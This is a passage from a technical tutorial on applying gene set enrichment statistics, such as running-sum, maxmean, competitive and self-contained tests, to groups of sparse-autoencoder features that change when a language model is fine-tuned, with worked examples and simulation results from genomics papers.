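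When the score is positive, the leading-edge subset consists of the members at or before the peak. For slang, these are the features at ranks 1 and 3. Their labels are the ones to read first, since these features produced the score. When the score is negative, the subset comes from the other end of the list.

Normalization is necessary because small groups reach high scores by chance more easily than large ones. In a long list of independent features, the average unweighted chance score is about 0.19 for a group of 20 and 0.06 for a group of 200. An enrichment score of 0.4 is about twice the chance level for the small group and more than six times that for the large one. Even the normalized score doesn't measure how much the features changed. If every feature in both groups rose by the same small amount, the larger group would usually have the higher normalized score.

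Using the whole list can also reveal agreement between studies whose top results look different. Subramanian's team compared two studies of survival in lung cancer, with 62 patients in Boston and 86 in Michigan. Only 12 genes were among the 100 most strongly linked to poor survival in both studies. But when the team treated Boston's top 100 genes as a gene set and scored it on Michigan's full ranking, the set was strongly enriched, and the reverse test gave the same result. With gene sets from databases, 5 of the 8 enriched sets in Boston were identical or related to 6 of the 11 in Michigan. The team used a loose false discovery rate of 25% and relied on its own judgment to decide which sets were related. A third, smaller study had no significant sets.

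The same technique can test whether two fine-tuned models changed in similar ways. The group is the 100 features that increased most in one model, and the ranking comes from the changes in the other. Both comparisons have to use the same frozen dictionary.

### Simpler scores based on averages

The simplest alternative to the running sum that still uses every score is the group mean, which directly measures how much the group changed. Increases and decreases cancel out in a mean, so another option is the mean of the absolute scores, which ignores direction.

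*On testing the significance of sets of genes* (Efron and Tibshirani, 2007) proposed a compromise called the maxmean statistic. It sums the positive scores in a gene set and the absolute values of the negative scores separately, divides each total by the number of genes in the set, and keeps the larger result. In the paper's example, a set of 100 genes has 99 scores of −0.5 and one of 10. The positive part is 10/100 = 0.1 and the negative part is 49.5/100 = 0.495, so maxmean is 0.495 in the negative direction. Dividing by all 100 genes prevents the single large score from dominating.

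They compared these statistics on simulated data with 1,000 genes, 50 samples in each of two classes, and 50 sets of 20 genes. Only one set changed, in one of five ways. The table gives its average p-value over 20 runs, with changes in units of the noise in one measurement:

| Change in the set | Mean | Mean of absolute scores | Maxmean | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 genes rise by 0.2 | 0.014 | 0.133 | 0.012 | 0.032 |
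| 15 genes rise by 0.3 | 0.005 | 0.035 | 0.002 | 0.016 |
| 10 genes rise by 0.4 | 0.014 | 0.032 | 0.002 | 0.031 |
| 5 genes rise by 0.6 | 0.074 | 0.081 | 0.014 | 0.069 |
| 10 genes rise and 10 fall by 0.4 | 0.587 | 0.0005 | 0.018 | 0.233 |

The mean detects many small shifts in one direction but not a balanced mixture of increases and decreases. The mean of absolute scores is best for the mixture and worst when all 20 genes rise slightly, because the rise shrinks the absolute values of some negative scores. Maxmean has a low p-value in every row. But the weaker direction has little effect on it, as *Bayesian Gene Set Analysis* (2010) points out. If 50 of 100 genes score −2 and the rest score zero, maxmean is 1, and it stays at 1 if the other 50 rise to +2.

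The table doesn't include sets in which a few genes change a lot. Caballé-Mestres, Berenguer-Llergo and Stephan-Otto Attolini (2023), in *Roastgsa*, simulated such sets and found that maxmean and the mean of absolute scores detected them most often. Maxmean was usually second best for both these sets and sets in which all genes shifted together. The mean of absolute scores lost power compared with maxmean when the genes were nearly uncorrelated, which may explain its weak result for five changed genes in Efron and Tibshirani's simulation, where all genes were independent.

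The direction of change matters at least as much as the choice between an average and a running sum. In *A general modular framework for gene set enrichment analysis*, Ackermann and Strimmer (2009) compared 261 combinations of methods on simulated data. The mean of signed scores found at least 94% of the sets in which all genes rose, but at most 1% of those in which half rose and half fell. Squaring the scores before averaging raised detection of the mixed sets to 85% if their genes were correlated and 100% if they were independent, but lowered detection of the rising sets to 67% and 92%, respectively.

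With squared scores, the running sum found fewer of the changed sets than the mean did in all eight scenarios. Researchers normally apply the running sum to signed scores, so this doesn't establish how well it works in ordinary use. But Efron and Tibshirani used signed scores, and the running sum had a higher p-value than maxmean in all five of their cases.

Tests on real data are less clear, because nobody knows which gene sets changed. Caballé-Mestres and colleagues compared each method's ranking of gene sets with outside ratings of how relevant each set is to the disease. The mean of absolute scores did better than chance in 9 of 16 cancer datasets, while the other methods did so in only 2. They suggest that many pathways contain both genes that promote a process and genes that inhibit it.

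Hung, Yang and colleagues (2011), in a review also titled *Gene set enrichment analysis*, reached a different conclusion using 132 real datasets. They measured how often other methods confirmed the sets each method reported. The running sum and a test based on ranks had the best agreement, while the mean and median reported the most sets but agreed poorly with the rest. Agreement is an imperfect standard, since methods with the same flaw will agree, but the result is still a reason to suspect that some of the extra sets the mean and median reported are false positives.

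For features, it is sensible to compute both the signed mean and the mean of absolute scores, and to count both when correcting for multiple tests. A group with a high signed mean became more active overall. A group with a high absolute mean but a signed mean near zero has members that moved in opposite directions, as when slang replaces formal wording. An analyst who wants a single number can use maxmean. The running sum is also useful because it provides a leading-edge subset.

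### Accuracy compared with over-representation tests

Ziemann and colleagues measured how much accuracy the full ranking adds. They created 200 random sets of 30 genes and chose five to shift upward and five to shift downward. From one deeply sequenced sample they generated three control samples and three case samples, added random noise to each gene, and shifted the genes in the chosen sets by a log fold change of 0.5. On the usual base-2 scale, that is an increase of about 41% or a decrease of about 29%. They repeated this 1,000 times at each noise level.

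They then ran a fast version of GSEA on the full ranking. For the over-representation test, they used the genes with a false discovery rate below 5%, or the top 200 genes if fewer than 200 qualified. Precision is the share of reported sets that truly changed, and recall is the share of changed sets that the method reported. GSEA's precision averaged 0.94, similar to that of a correctly implemented over-representation test, but its recall was 64% higher in relative terms. As the noise increased, GSEA's precision fell from 0.95 to 0.91, while the over-representation test's precision fell more steeply.

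The design favors ranked-list tests because every gene in a changed set shifts by the same modest amount. The genes within each random set also have no shared noise, a major source of false positives in real data. The size of the advantage might therefore be different for features.

A check on real data supports the general result. The team analyzed tumor and normal tissue from 37 lung cancer patients, then repeated the analysis with smaller random groups of patients. With only five patients, GSEA typically recovered 73% of the pathways from the full analysis, compared with 42% for the over-representation test. A smaller share of GSEA's findings conflicted with the full analysis. This checks consistency, so it would not detect an error that affects both the full and the reduced data.

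Ziemann's team recommends ranked-list methods when each gene can be scored, and over-representation tests for yes-or-no lists. Most change scores give a value for each feature, so they suit ranked-list methods. A list of features that exist in only one of the two models is a yes-or-no list, so the over-representation test is still the right choice for it.

### Features that tie at zero

In the constructed example of the model fine-tuned on bad advice, 53,536 of the 65,536 features are inactive in both models, so they tie at zero. If the analyst leaves them in the list, a group can get a high enrichment score without any distinctive change.

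Suppose all members of a small group are active, and half rise and half fall, as active features generally do. As the running sum passes the roughly 6,000 rising features, it gains about 0.5 from the group and loses about 6,000/65,536, or 0.09, from the rest, so it reaches about 0.41. If the list held just the 12,000 active features, the loss over the same stretch would also be about 0.5, and the running sum would stay near zero.

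Ranking only the 12,000 active features, as in the over-representation test, fixes this problem. Group means should also exclude inactive features. The "advice" group has 1,000 features, 600 of them inactive, and including those 600 would shrink its mean by 60%. Some features will still tie, and their order within a tie is arbitrary, so the running sum should count each block of tied features as a single step.

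Other work with sparse features restricts its lists in the same way. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) ranks features by their estimated effect on a model's answer. Only about 10,700 to 31,100 features have a nonzero score on any one example, so it selects the top percentage of those, not of the whole dictionary. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026), which studies models for tissue images, groups only the features that are active on its test images.

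Scores from a crosscoder need a different adjustment, because unchanged features don't score zero. In Kassem and colleagues' version of the relative decoder norm, a feature specific to the base model scores 1, a shared feature 0.5 and a feature specific to the fine-tuned model 0. Without adjustment, GSEA would give new features almost no weight and shared features a lot. Subtracting each score from 0.5 gives shared features a score of zero and new features a positive score.

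### Extreme scores and rare features

Change scores tend to have heavy tails, with a few features changing far more than the rest. If the top feature in the ten-feature table had a change score of 30 instead of 3, the weighted enrichment score for slang would rise from 0.78 to 0.93 and the group mean from 1.5 to 10.5. That one feature would then account for nearly the whole result. Rare features cause a related problem because their scores can depend on a handful of tokens.

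A paired t-statistic handles both problems fairly well. For each prompt, the analyst subtracts the feature's average activation in the base model from its average in the fine-tuned model. The score is then

t = d̄ / (s/√n)

where d̄ is the mean of these differences over n prompts and s is their standard deviation. A feature that changes on only one prompt gets a score of exactly 1 or −1, however large the change, because a single extreme value raises d̄ and s together. If a feature changes by the same amount on k prompts out of many, its score is about √k, so 4 prompts give a score of 2 and 100 prompts give about 10. A high score therefore requires a change that recurs across prompts.

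With only a few dozen prompts, s can be too small by chance, which makes t too large. Ackermann and Strimmer recommend a regularized t-statistic for small samples, which pulls unusually small variances toward the typical value. If a few scores still dominate, the analyst can repeat the test using ranks instead of scores. Ranks should be a check rather than the main analysis, since Ackermann and Strimmer found fewer of the previously reported gene sets when they used ranks on real cancer data. Another easy check is to recompute the result without the group's highest-scoring feature.

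Biologists often use scores that depend more directly on statistical significance. *Enhancing Interpretation of Functional Enrichment Analysis Results with Advanced Network Visualizations* recommends multiplying the log fold change by −log₁₀ of the p-value. *Early Retinal UCHL1 Dysregulation Coupled With Synaptic Loss Reflects Alzheimer's Disease Severity* uses only −log₁₀ of the p-value, with a plus or minus sign for the direction of change.

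Both formulas give rare features low scores, but they make the heavy tail heavier. Suppose three features each become active on four times as many tokens, going from 1 to 4, from 10 to 40 and from 100 to 400. If we treat tokens as independent, the product formula gives scores of about 0.9, 9 and 86. A weighted running sum or a group mean would mostly reflect the features that are active most often.

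The t-statistic also favors frequent features, though much less strongly. Similarly, Caballé-Mestres and colleagues found that gene sets with many weakly expressed members were harder to detect, even when the true change was equally large. A low score for a group of rare features may therefore mean only that the prompts seldom activated them. The analyst can add prompts on the group's topic, chosen without looking at the change scores, and rerun the comparison.

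## Two meanings of "more than expected": competitive and self-contained tests

A p-value compares a group's result with what chance would produce, but there are two ways to define chance. An over-representation test compares the group with the rest of the active features. An analyst could instead ignore the other features and ask how many of the group's features would appear to change if fine-tuning had affected none of the group. The two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions about the same group.

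### The two null hypotheses

A null hypothesis is the claim that a test tries to reject. Goeman and Bühlmann (2007), in *Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets*, distinguish two null hypotheses that researchers had often confused. For features, they are:

- **Competitive:** the features in the group changed at most as often as the features outside it.
- **Self-contained:** no feature in the group changed.

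Both meanings refer to features that truly changed, not to those that pass a significance test, since some unchanged features pass by chance and some changed ones fail.

*Simultaneous enrichment analysis of all possible gene-sets* (Ebrahimpoor, Spitali and colleagues, 2020) uses the same notation for both null hypotheses. If π(S) is the share of features in group S that truly changed, and π(Sᶜ) is the share outside it, the self-contained null hypothesis is π(S) = 0 and the competitive one is π(S) ≤ π(Sᶜ). If π(S) is zero, it can't exceed π(Sᶜ), so the competitive null hypothesis is true whenever the self-contained one is, but the reverse doesn't hold. The self-contained null hypothesis is therefore stricter and easier to reject, since one changed feature in the group makes it false. The two are equivalent only if nothing outside the group changed.

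Ackermann and Strimmer list a third option, the nested null hypothesis, which compares the group with all features, including those in the group. If the comparison uses shares, the question is the same as when comparing the group with the features outside it. The overall share is an average of the shares inside and outside the group, so the group's share is above the overall share exactly when it is above the share outside.

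The competitive null hypothesis can also be about the size of the changes instead of their number. Wu and Smyth (2012), in *Camera*, define it as the average change being the same inside and outside the set, with or without regard to direction. Comparing averages can give a different answer from counting changed features. Suppose every feature in a set rises by 0.1, while outside the set 30% of features rise by 1.0 and the rest stay the same. The set has a higher share of changed features (100% compared with 30%) but a smaller average change (0.1 compared with 0.3).

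### A group that changed, but less than the rest

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on customer-service conversations in which the assistant flatters the customer. On the test prompts, 12,000 features are active, and 3,600 of them pass a per-feature test for change at p < 0.05. One of the groups contains 400 active features about computer code.

| Active features | Pass | Do not pass | Total | Share that pass |
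|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code group | 60 | 340 | 400 | 15% |
| Outside the group | 3,540 | 8,060 | 11,600 | 30.5% |
| Total | 3,600 | 8,400 | 12,000 | 30% |

Goeman and Bühlmann's example of a self-contained test uses only the first row. If no code feature had changed, each would have a 5% chance of passing, so about 20 of the 400 would pass. Treating the features as independent, the probability of 60 or more is

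P(X ≥ 60) = Σ C(400, i) × 0.05^i × 0.95^(400 − i), summed over i from 60 to 400

This is about one in 20 trillion, so the test rejects the self-contained null hypothesis.

The competitive test compares the group with the other features. At the overall rate of 30%, 120 code features would pass, but only 60 do, so the enrichment is 0.5. The one-sided p-value is close to 1. A two-sided test would give a very small p-value, but only because the code group changed significantly less than the rest.

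Both results are correct. If the per-feature test detects every real change, about 42 of the code features truly changed and the other 18 flagged ones are false alarms. Those 42 are 11% of the group, compared with 27% of the features outside it. Fine-tuning therefore changed some code features, but it did not change them more often than other features.

### The case for self-contained tests

Goeman and Bühlmann recommend self-contained tests, partly because the null hypothesis of these tests always has a clear meaning. They also want group tests to agree with tests of single genes. For a group with only one feature, their self-contained test gives the same result as the per-feature test, but the competitive test does not. In the example, 30% of all active features pass, so a group of one passing feature gets a competitive p-value of 0.3, no matter how strongly that feature changed.

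A self-contained test also works on the full list of features. About 600 of the 12,000 would pass if fine-tuning had changed nothing, so the 3,600 that did pass are clear evidence of change. Goeman and Bühlmann suggest this as a first check on the data, because if the full list shows no change, there is little hope of finding any in the groups. A competitive test can't be used on the full list because there are no features outside it to compare with.

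Their other main argument is that most competitive tests treat genes as the independent observations, so their p-values can be far too small when genes vary together. Self-contained tests can usually treat patients as the independent observations instead. *A Biological Evaluation of Six Gene Set Analysis Methods* followed this argument and selected five self-contained tests to compare, then added GSEA because it was the most widely used method.

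### When almost every group passes

Self-contained tests are much less useful when change is widespread. In the example, suppose the analyst tests 300 groups and uses the Bonferroni correction. A group of 400 features would then be significant if as few as 38 of them (9.5%) passed. The average rate is 30%, so a group could change far less than the rest of the dictionary and still be significant.

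Ebrahimpoor and colleagues found this pattern in muscle tissue from mice with a form of muscular dystrophy. They estimated that 23.5% of the 13,985 measured genes had changed. Of 209 gene sets from one database, 169 contained at least one changed gene, too many to be much help in identifying the processes involved in the disease. Only 11 had a significantly higher share of changed genes than the data as a whole, and these included several for inflammation and the breakdown of fat, processes that researchers already associated with the disease.

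*Toward a gold standard for benchmarking gene set enrichment analysis* (Geistlinger, Csaba and colleagues, 2020) compared ten methods on datasets covering 42 diseases, most of them cancers. In the cancer sequencing data, 34–79% of genes differed between tumor and normal tissue. Two self-contained methods, GlobalTest and SAM-GS, often reported every gene set as significant, while four competitive methods, including GSEA, often reported none. The choice of null hypothesis could determine which of these results a researcher got from the same data.

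Faulty p-values do not fully explain the long lists. When the team shuffled the diagnoses in a leukemia dataset 1,000 times, the methods' false positive rates averaged about 5%, as they should, although the self-contained methods had much higher rates in some shuffles. With the real diagnoses, GlobalTest and SAM-GS flagged all random sets of more than 50 genes. The genes in a random set have no common function, but if many genes in the data have changed, a large set will include some of them. The team recommends reporting the overall share of changed genes with any self-contained result, because this share largely determines how many sets are significant.

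Tests differ in how sensitive they are to a few changed members. Poisson, Taylor and Ghosh (2011), in *Integrative set enrichment testing for multiple omics platforms*, repeat the common objection that a single changed gene may be enough to reject the self-contained null hypothesis. One extra passing feature among 400 would barely affect the result of the binomial test above, but it might affect the result of a test based on the sum of squared scores if that feature changed enough.

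### The case for competitive tests

Wu and Smyth accept that a self-contained test is suitable for testing whether one particular process is relevant to an experiment, but they prefer a competitive test for separating the most important processes from the less important ones. The competitive null hypothesis can be true even if every gene in the set has changed, so widespread change doesn't automatically make every set significant.

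Geistlinger and colleagues found some support for this view. They compared each method's ranking of gene sets with an independent ranking by relevance to the disease, and competitive methods generally placed the relevant sets higher. The independent ranking relied partly on how often papers mention a gene together with the disease, so it probably favors well-studied genes. But this bias should affect both kinds of test, so it doesn't obviously explain why competitive methods did better.

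The main objection to competitive tests, apart from their p-values, is that they make enrichment a zero-sum game between gene sets. Suppose the same 60 code features pass but only 8% of the features outside the group do. We would then expect about 33 passing features in the group, and its enrichment would be 1.8 instead of 0.5. Code would become a significant theme, even though the code features changed by exactly the same amount. If the groups cover the whole list without overlapping, their average enrichment, weighted by size, is always 1, so one group can be above 1 only if another is below it.

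This makes it risky to compare enrichments across models. If the code group's enrichment falls from 1.8 to 0.5 after longer training, the effect on code may be unchanged while the effect on everything else has grown. The objection is weaker when a user wants to know which themes stand out within one model, because that question is also relative. Poisson and colleagues note that even critics acknowledge that a relative measure is useful when many genes have changed. Reporting the share of changed features next to the enrichment would prevent most misreadings.

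Competitive tests remain common. Wu and Smyth's method, CAMERA, estimates how strongly the genes in a set vary together and adjusts the p-value accordingly, so analysts can run a competitive test without assuming that genes are independent. *Dietary Responses in the Diabetic Brain* applies CAMERA to a 2026 release of gene sets.

Later comparisons of the two kinds of test haven't settled the debate. *On the influence of several factors on pathway enrichment analysis* (Mubeen, Kodamullil and colleagues, 2022) reviews 12 of them and finds contradictory results. Self-contained methods usually reported more significant sets, but one study found that GlobalTest reported fewer than the competitive methods. Another found no clear difference in how well the two kinds of method ranked relevant sets. Mubeen and colleagues suggest that differences in set sizes and in the share of changed genes could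 explain some of the conflicts. GlobalTest, for example, works well when many genes in a set change slightly and poorly when only a few change, so a method's behavior depends on more than its null hypothesis.

### Where gene set enrichment analysis fits

GSEA combines the two kinds of test. Its score is competitive because the running sum compares a gene set with the rest of the ranked list. But its p-value comes from shuffling the patients' diagnoses, which removes the real differences from every gene, inside and outside the set. The score is therefore tested against the assumption that no gene has changed, as in a self-contained test. Goeman and Bühlmann call GSEA a hybrid and suspect that this mismatch explains why it sometimes has low power.

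In the code example, the analyst could shuffle by randomly swapping the labels "base" and "fine-tuned" for each prompt and then recomputing every feature's p-value. What happens next depends on what the analyst counts:

| Count in each shuffle | Average over shuffles | Count in the real data | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code features with p < 0.05 | 20 | 60 | Self-contained |
| Code features among the 3,600 lowest p-values | 120 | 60 | Hybrid |

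The hybrid count behaves like a competitive test here, since 60 is well below 120. A small p-value from a hybrid test is harder to interpret. Ebrahimpoor and colleagues cite Maciejewski (2014), which showed that the null hypothesis of such tests is false as soon as any gene changes, inside or outside the set, so rejecting it doesn't strictly establish that the set changed more than the rest. They also cite a later proof by Debrabant that GSEA tests the competitive null hypothesis, but only under strong assumptions.

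Maciejewski's simulations suggest that GSEA has more power than Goeman and Bühlmann suspected. Mubeen and colleagues report that GSEA detected changed sets more often than several other tests that shuffle patients, although the other tests improved as more genes in the set changed. GSEA is therefore a reasonable tool for ranking groups, but a small p-value from it supports the claim "this group changed more than the others" less strongly than users tend to assume.

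Restandardization is meant to combine the two approaches. It shuffles the labels, then rescales the shuffled scores to match the average and spread of scores for randomly drawn gene sets. In the code example, this would move the reference point for the first count from 20 to about 120, the number of passing features in a random group of 400. Ackermann and Strimmer warn that the resulting p-values may be hard to interpret because the procedure mixes the two null hypotheses.

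### Why fine-tuning makes the self-contained hypothesis almost always false

Fine-tuning usually changes many of a model's weights at once. If any of these weights come before the layer that the dictionary describes, almost every active feature will shift at least slightly. The measurements also contain very little noise, since running the same model on the same text twice gives nearly identical activations. The uncertainty comes mainly from the choice of prompts, and a feature's average shift over all possible prompts is very unlikely to be exactly zero.

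Whether a tiny shift is significant then depends mainly on the number of prompts. Consider a feature whose true average shift is 0.05 standard deviations of the differences between prompts, which is probably too small to matter for most purposes. Its expected t-statistic is 0.05√n for n prompts:

| Prompts | Expected t-statistic | Probability that the feature passes at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 8% |
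| 1,600 | 2 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 99.9% |

With enough prompts, nearly every active feature passes, and so does nearly every group. A competitive test that counts passing features also stops working, because no group can have a much higher pass rate than the others when all the rates are close to 100%.

One solution is to define "changed" as a shift larger than some minimum, such as 0.2 standard deviations, and test each feature against that minimum instead of zero. The self-contained null hypothesis then becomes "no feature in the group shifted by more than 0.2", which can actually be true. For competitive tests, Wu and Smyth's comparison of average changes avoids the problem, since adding prompts makes the averages more precise but doesn't push them all toward the same value.

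Ebrahimpoor and colleagues replace both null hypotheses with π(S) ≤ c, where π(S) is the share of changed members in set S and c can be any share. Setting c to zero gives the self-contained test, and setting it to the overall share of changed features gives the competitive test. Their method also calculates a lower limit for the share of changed members in each set. In the mouse data, the set for oxidative damage had 37 measured genes. If a test shows that every selection of 28 of them contains at least one changed gene, then at most 27 are unchanged, so at least 10 changed. This gives a lower limit of 27%, just above the overall share of 23.5%.

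The method corrects for every possible group, so an analyst can choose both the groups and c after seeing the results. This would make it safe to test clusters built from the changed features themselves, even though ordinary tests produce false themes from such clusters. The method requires that the p-values of the unchanged features are not strongly negatively correlated. The error guarantee is less firm for the competitive version because the overall share is only an estimate. If "changed" means any shift at all, the lower limits will still rise with the number of prompts.

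### A safety check and a summary need different tests

The right null hypothesis depends on what the user wants to know. Someone worried about one behavior, such as flattery, needs to know whether the features related to it changed at all. A self-contained test with a minimum size checks this. A competitive test could miss the problem. If fine-tuning changed a third of all features, a flattery group in which a third of the features changed would not stand out.

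A safety check also has to deal with negative results. Ebrahimpoor and colleagues provide only lower limits because no test can prove that a feature didn't change. A p-value of 0.4 for the flattery group may mean that the group is unaffected or that there were too few prompts. A confidence interval for the group's average shift is more informative. If it runs from −0.01 to 0.03 standard deviations, a large overall shift is unlikely, but an interval from −0.3 to 0.5 is too wide to rule one out. The average size of the shifts, regardless of direction, needs a similar check.

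A competitive test is the better starting point for summarizing what fine-tuning did, because a list of 250 significant groups out of 300 is not a useful summary. Geistlinger and colleagues suggest relaxing the correction for multiple tests when the goal is to rank gene sets for further study, because competitive methods often find no significant sets after the correction. An analyst could do the same with groups of features, provided they present the groups as candidates and then test them by steering.

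### Comparing with a control fine-tune

A competitive test finds the themes that changed most within one model, but these may not be specific to its training data. If any training on customer-service conversations changes the features for answer format, a competitive test will report answer format whether or not the data contain flattery. To separate the effect of flattery from the effect of customer-service training, an analyst can train a control fine-tune, a model fine-tuned in the same way on data without the behavior of interest. The analyst could train the control on the same number of customer-service conversations, with similar topics and lengths but no flattery.

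With the same frozen dictionary for all models, the score for feature j is the change in the model of interest minus the change in the control:

(a_j^ft − a_j^base) − (a_j^control − a_j^base) = a_j^ft − a_j^control

Here a_j is the feature's average activation over the same prompts in each model. The base model cancels out, so the analyst can compare the two fine-tuned models directly. The null hypothesis for a group is that none of its features differ between the model of interest and the control. This hypothesis is self-contained because it involves no features outside the group. Using the control instead of the base model as the standard of comparison removes widespread changes that both kinds of training cause, and removing such changes is a major reason for using competitive tests.

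A competitive test can still be used with the control. Wu and Smyth define their test for any comparison between experimental conditions, including a difference between two differences. Applied to the scores above, it tests whether the flattery data affected one group more than the others. This is useful if the two sets of conversations differ in several ways and many groups pass the self-contained test.

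The following continuation of the example has invented numbers that make the three standards disagree. Chance alone would let 5% of each group pass.

| Group | Active features | Pass against base | Changed at all? | Changed more than the rest? | Pass against control | Differs from control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 400 | 60 (15%) | Yes | No | 21 (5%) | No |
| Answer format | 200 | 120 (60%) | Yes | Yes | 11 (6%) | No |
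| Flattery | 50 | 14 (28%) | Yes | No | 12 (24%) | Yes |

The self-contained test against the base model flags all three groups. The competitive test selects answer format, which changed most but would have changed after fine-tuning on any customer-service data. Only the comparison with the control singles out flattery, even though its share of changed features is slightly below the average of 30%.

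An analyst could also keep the comparison with the base model and use the control to choose c in Ebrahimpoor and colleagues' method. If an estimated 10% of code features changed in the control, setting c to 10% tests whether a larger share changed in the model of interest. This is less sensitive than comparing the model of interest directly with the control. The same share of features could change in both models but in opposite directions, and only the direct comparison would detect that difference.

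What a comparison with a control shows depends on what the control has in common with the model of interest. A control trained on unrelated text would leave customer service as a theme, while one trained on polite customer service might remove part of the flattery effect. A more serious problem for safety is that both sets of conversations can make the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. If they do so equally, the comparison will show no difference in refusal, even though both models have become less safe. A check for a feared behavior should therefore always include the base model, and the control can help explain where a change came from.

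A single control is also not enough, because two models fine-tuned on the same conversations in a different random order will differ. With enough prompts, even these accidental differences become statistically significant. Attributing a difference to the flattery therefore requires several training runs of each kind.

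## What counts as an independent observation

A p-value refers to an imagined repetition of the study, so its meaning depends on what would be sampled again. A biologist repeating a study would normally measure the same genes in new patients. Someone repeating a comparison of a base model with a fine-tuned one could use new prompts, train the model again or learn a new dictionary. Each choice gives a different p-value for the same group of features, and the most common formulas assume the kind of repetition that usually matters least.

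### Drawing genes or drawing patients

Goeman and Bühlmann call the two options in genomics subject sampling and gene sampling. Subject sampling keeps the genes fixed and samples patients, so a small p-value is evidence that new patients would show the same pattern.

Gene sampling treats genes, rather than patients, as the independent observations. The hypergeometric formula behind the over-representation test describes draws from an urn of genes, each marked for whether it belongs to the gene set and whether it is on the list of changed genes. To repeat the study under this model, a biologist would have to draw new genes and measure them in the same patients. The p-value therefore doesn't generalize to new patients, although most readers assume it does.

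The apparent sample size also differs. A study of 10,000 genes in 20 patients has 20 independent observations under subject sampling and 10,000 under gene sampling. Goeman and Bühlmann discuss a method whose developers said it could yield significant results without experimental replication. That is true only under gene sampling. With one diseased and one healthy person, the method can show that a gene set differs between these two people, but not that it would differ between another such pair. Similarly, a comparison of one base model with one fine-tuned model can show that a feature set differs between these two models, but not that it would differ in another training run.

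### How shared noise creates false themes

Gene sampling also assumes that genes vary independently. To measure the damage when they don't, Goeman and Bühlmann simulated 5,000 datasets for each of several levels of correlation. Each dataset had 10,000 genes, divided into 100 sets of 100, and 20 subjects in two groups of ten. No gene truly differed between the groups. Genes in the same set were correlated with one another, and genes in different sets were not. The researchers ran a t-test on every gene, counted those with p < 0.05 as changed and applied the hypergeometric test to every set. The table gives the share of sets that the test wrongly called significant:

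| Correlation within sets | Nominal level 0.05 | Nominal level 0.001 | Nominal level 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2% | 0.06% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 3.3% | 0.06% | 0 |
| 0.3 | 5.8% | 0.7% | 0.06% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 4.9% | 1.8% |

A correlation of 0.3 looks almost harmless at the usual significance level of 0.05, but it makes false positives seven times as common as they should be at 0.001, and nearly 600 times as common at one in a million. The right-hand columns are the relevant ones for an analyst who tests hundreds of groups, because only very small p-values remain significant after correction for multiple tests. With 300 groups, a threshold of 0.001 and a correlation of 0.5, the test would produce about 15 false themes on average.

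If the 100 genes in a set were perfectly correlated, they would all pass the t-test or all fail it. All 100 would pass in 5% of sets, an outcome for which the hypergeometric formula gives a probability near zero. Weaker correlation has the same effect to a lesser degree. A set can therefore be significant just because its members vary together.

### Features, prompts and training runs

For language models there are three things to resample, and each supports a different claim:

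| Resampled | What stays fixed | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Both models and the prompts | Features of this kind changed more than others, in these models on these prompts |
| Prompts | Both models and the features | This fine-tuned model differs from its base on prompts like these |
| Training runs | The training recipe, the features and the prompts | Training of this kind has this effect |

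Drawing new features is more realistic than drawing new genes, because an analyst can train another dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared one dictionary with eight others that differed only in the random seed used in training. About 35% of the first dictionary's features appeared in none of the others. The hypergeometric p-value is still a poor guide to what a new dictionary would show, because features in a dictionary divide up the same activations and so are not independent draws.

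When prompts are the unit of observation, their tokens shouldn't be counted as separate observations. A thousand prompts of 200 tokens each give 200,000 activations per feature, but tokens from the same prompt share a topic and style. If the activations of two tokens from the same prompt have an average correlation of 0.05, the 200,000 activations carry about as much information as 18,000 independent ones. Averaging each feature's activations over each prompt first, as in the paired t-statistic, avoids this problem.

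### Swapping labels within prompts

Every prompt goes through both models, so the measurements come in pairs. If the models did not differ, the labels "base" and "fine-tuned" would be interchangeable within each pair. A permutation test uses this as follows:

1. For each prompt, compute every feature's difference between the models, as for the paired t-statistic.
2. Flip a coin for each prompt. On heads, reverse the sign of that prompt's differences for all features at once.
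3. Recompute the change scores and the group's statistic.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 9,999 times. Count the repetitions in which the statistic is at least as large as the real one, add 1, and divide by 10,000.

Reversing all features together preserves their correlations, so the test doesn't need to assume that features are independent. Rewordings of the same question should share one coin flip because they aren't independent prompts.

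In a small example with four prompts, a group's average shifts are +0.3, +0.2, +0.4 and −0.1, which total 0.8. There are 16 ways to assign the signs. Only the real assignment and the one with all four positive give a total of at least 0.8, so the one-sided p-value is 2/16, or 0.125. With 100 prompts, the number of assignments no longer limits how small the p-value can be.

The swaps use the same two sets of weights every time, so they can't show what a second training run would do. If σ_run is the typical accidental difference between runs and σ_prompt is the spread between prompts, a shift measured on n prompts has the variance

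σ_run² + σ_prompt²/n

Adding prompts shrinks only the second term. Suppose σ_prompt is 1, σ_run is 0.1 and the analyst uses 10,000 prompts. The standard error from prompts is 0.01, so typical chance variation between training runs would look like an effect of ten standard errors. The label swap would give the smallest p-value it can produce. That would be correct evidence that this model differs from its base, but the next model trained on the same data might not.

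### How much training runs differ

Chance differences of this size do occur. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent weeks interpreting differences between training recipes. They then trained one configuration three times with different seeds, and the three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same 1,000 questions. The 7.7-point gap was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured, and the variation between runs was about twice the error from the choice of questions. They calculate that reliably detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs of each configuration, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40.

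*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports a similar failure to replicate. With one run per training-set size, the error seemed to fall from 0.049 to 0.035 as the training set grew. With three new seeds, the average error was between 0.040 and 0.041 at all four sizes.

Some effects are much more stable. All three of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's models reasoned in Greek, whatever their scores. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) repeated each fine-tune with five seeds. Harmfulness rose above the base model's level every time, although in the most extreme case the final score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. One run may therefore be enough to detect a large shift in behavior, but it isn't enough to measure the size of the shift or compare two similar recipes.

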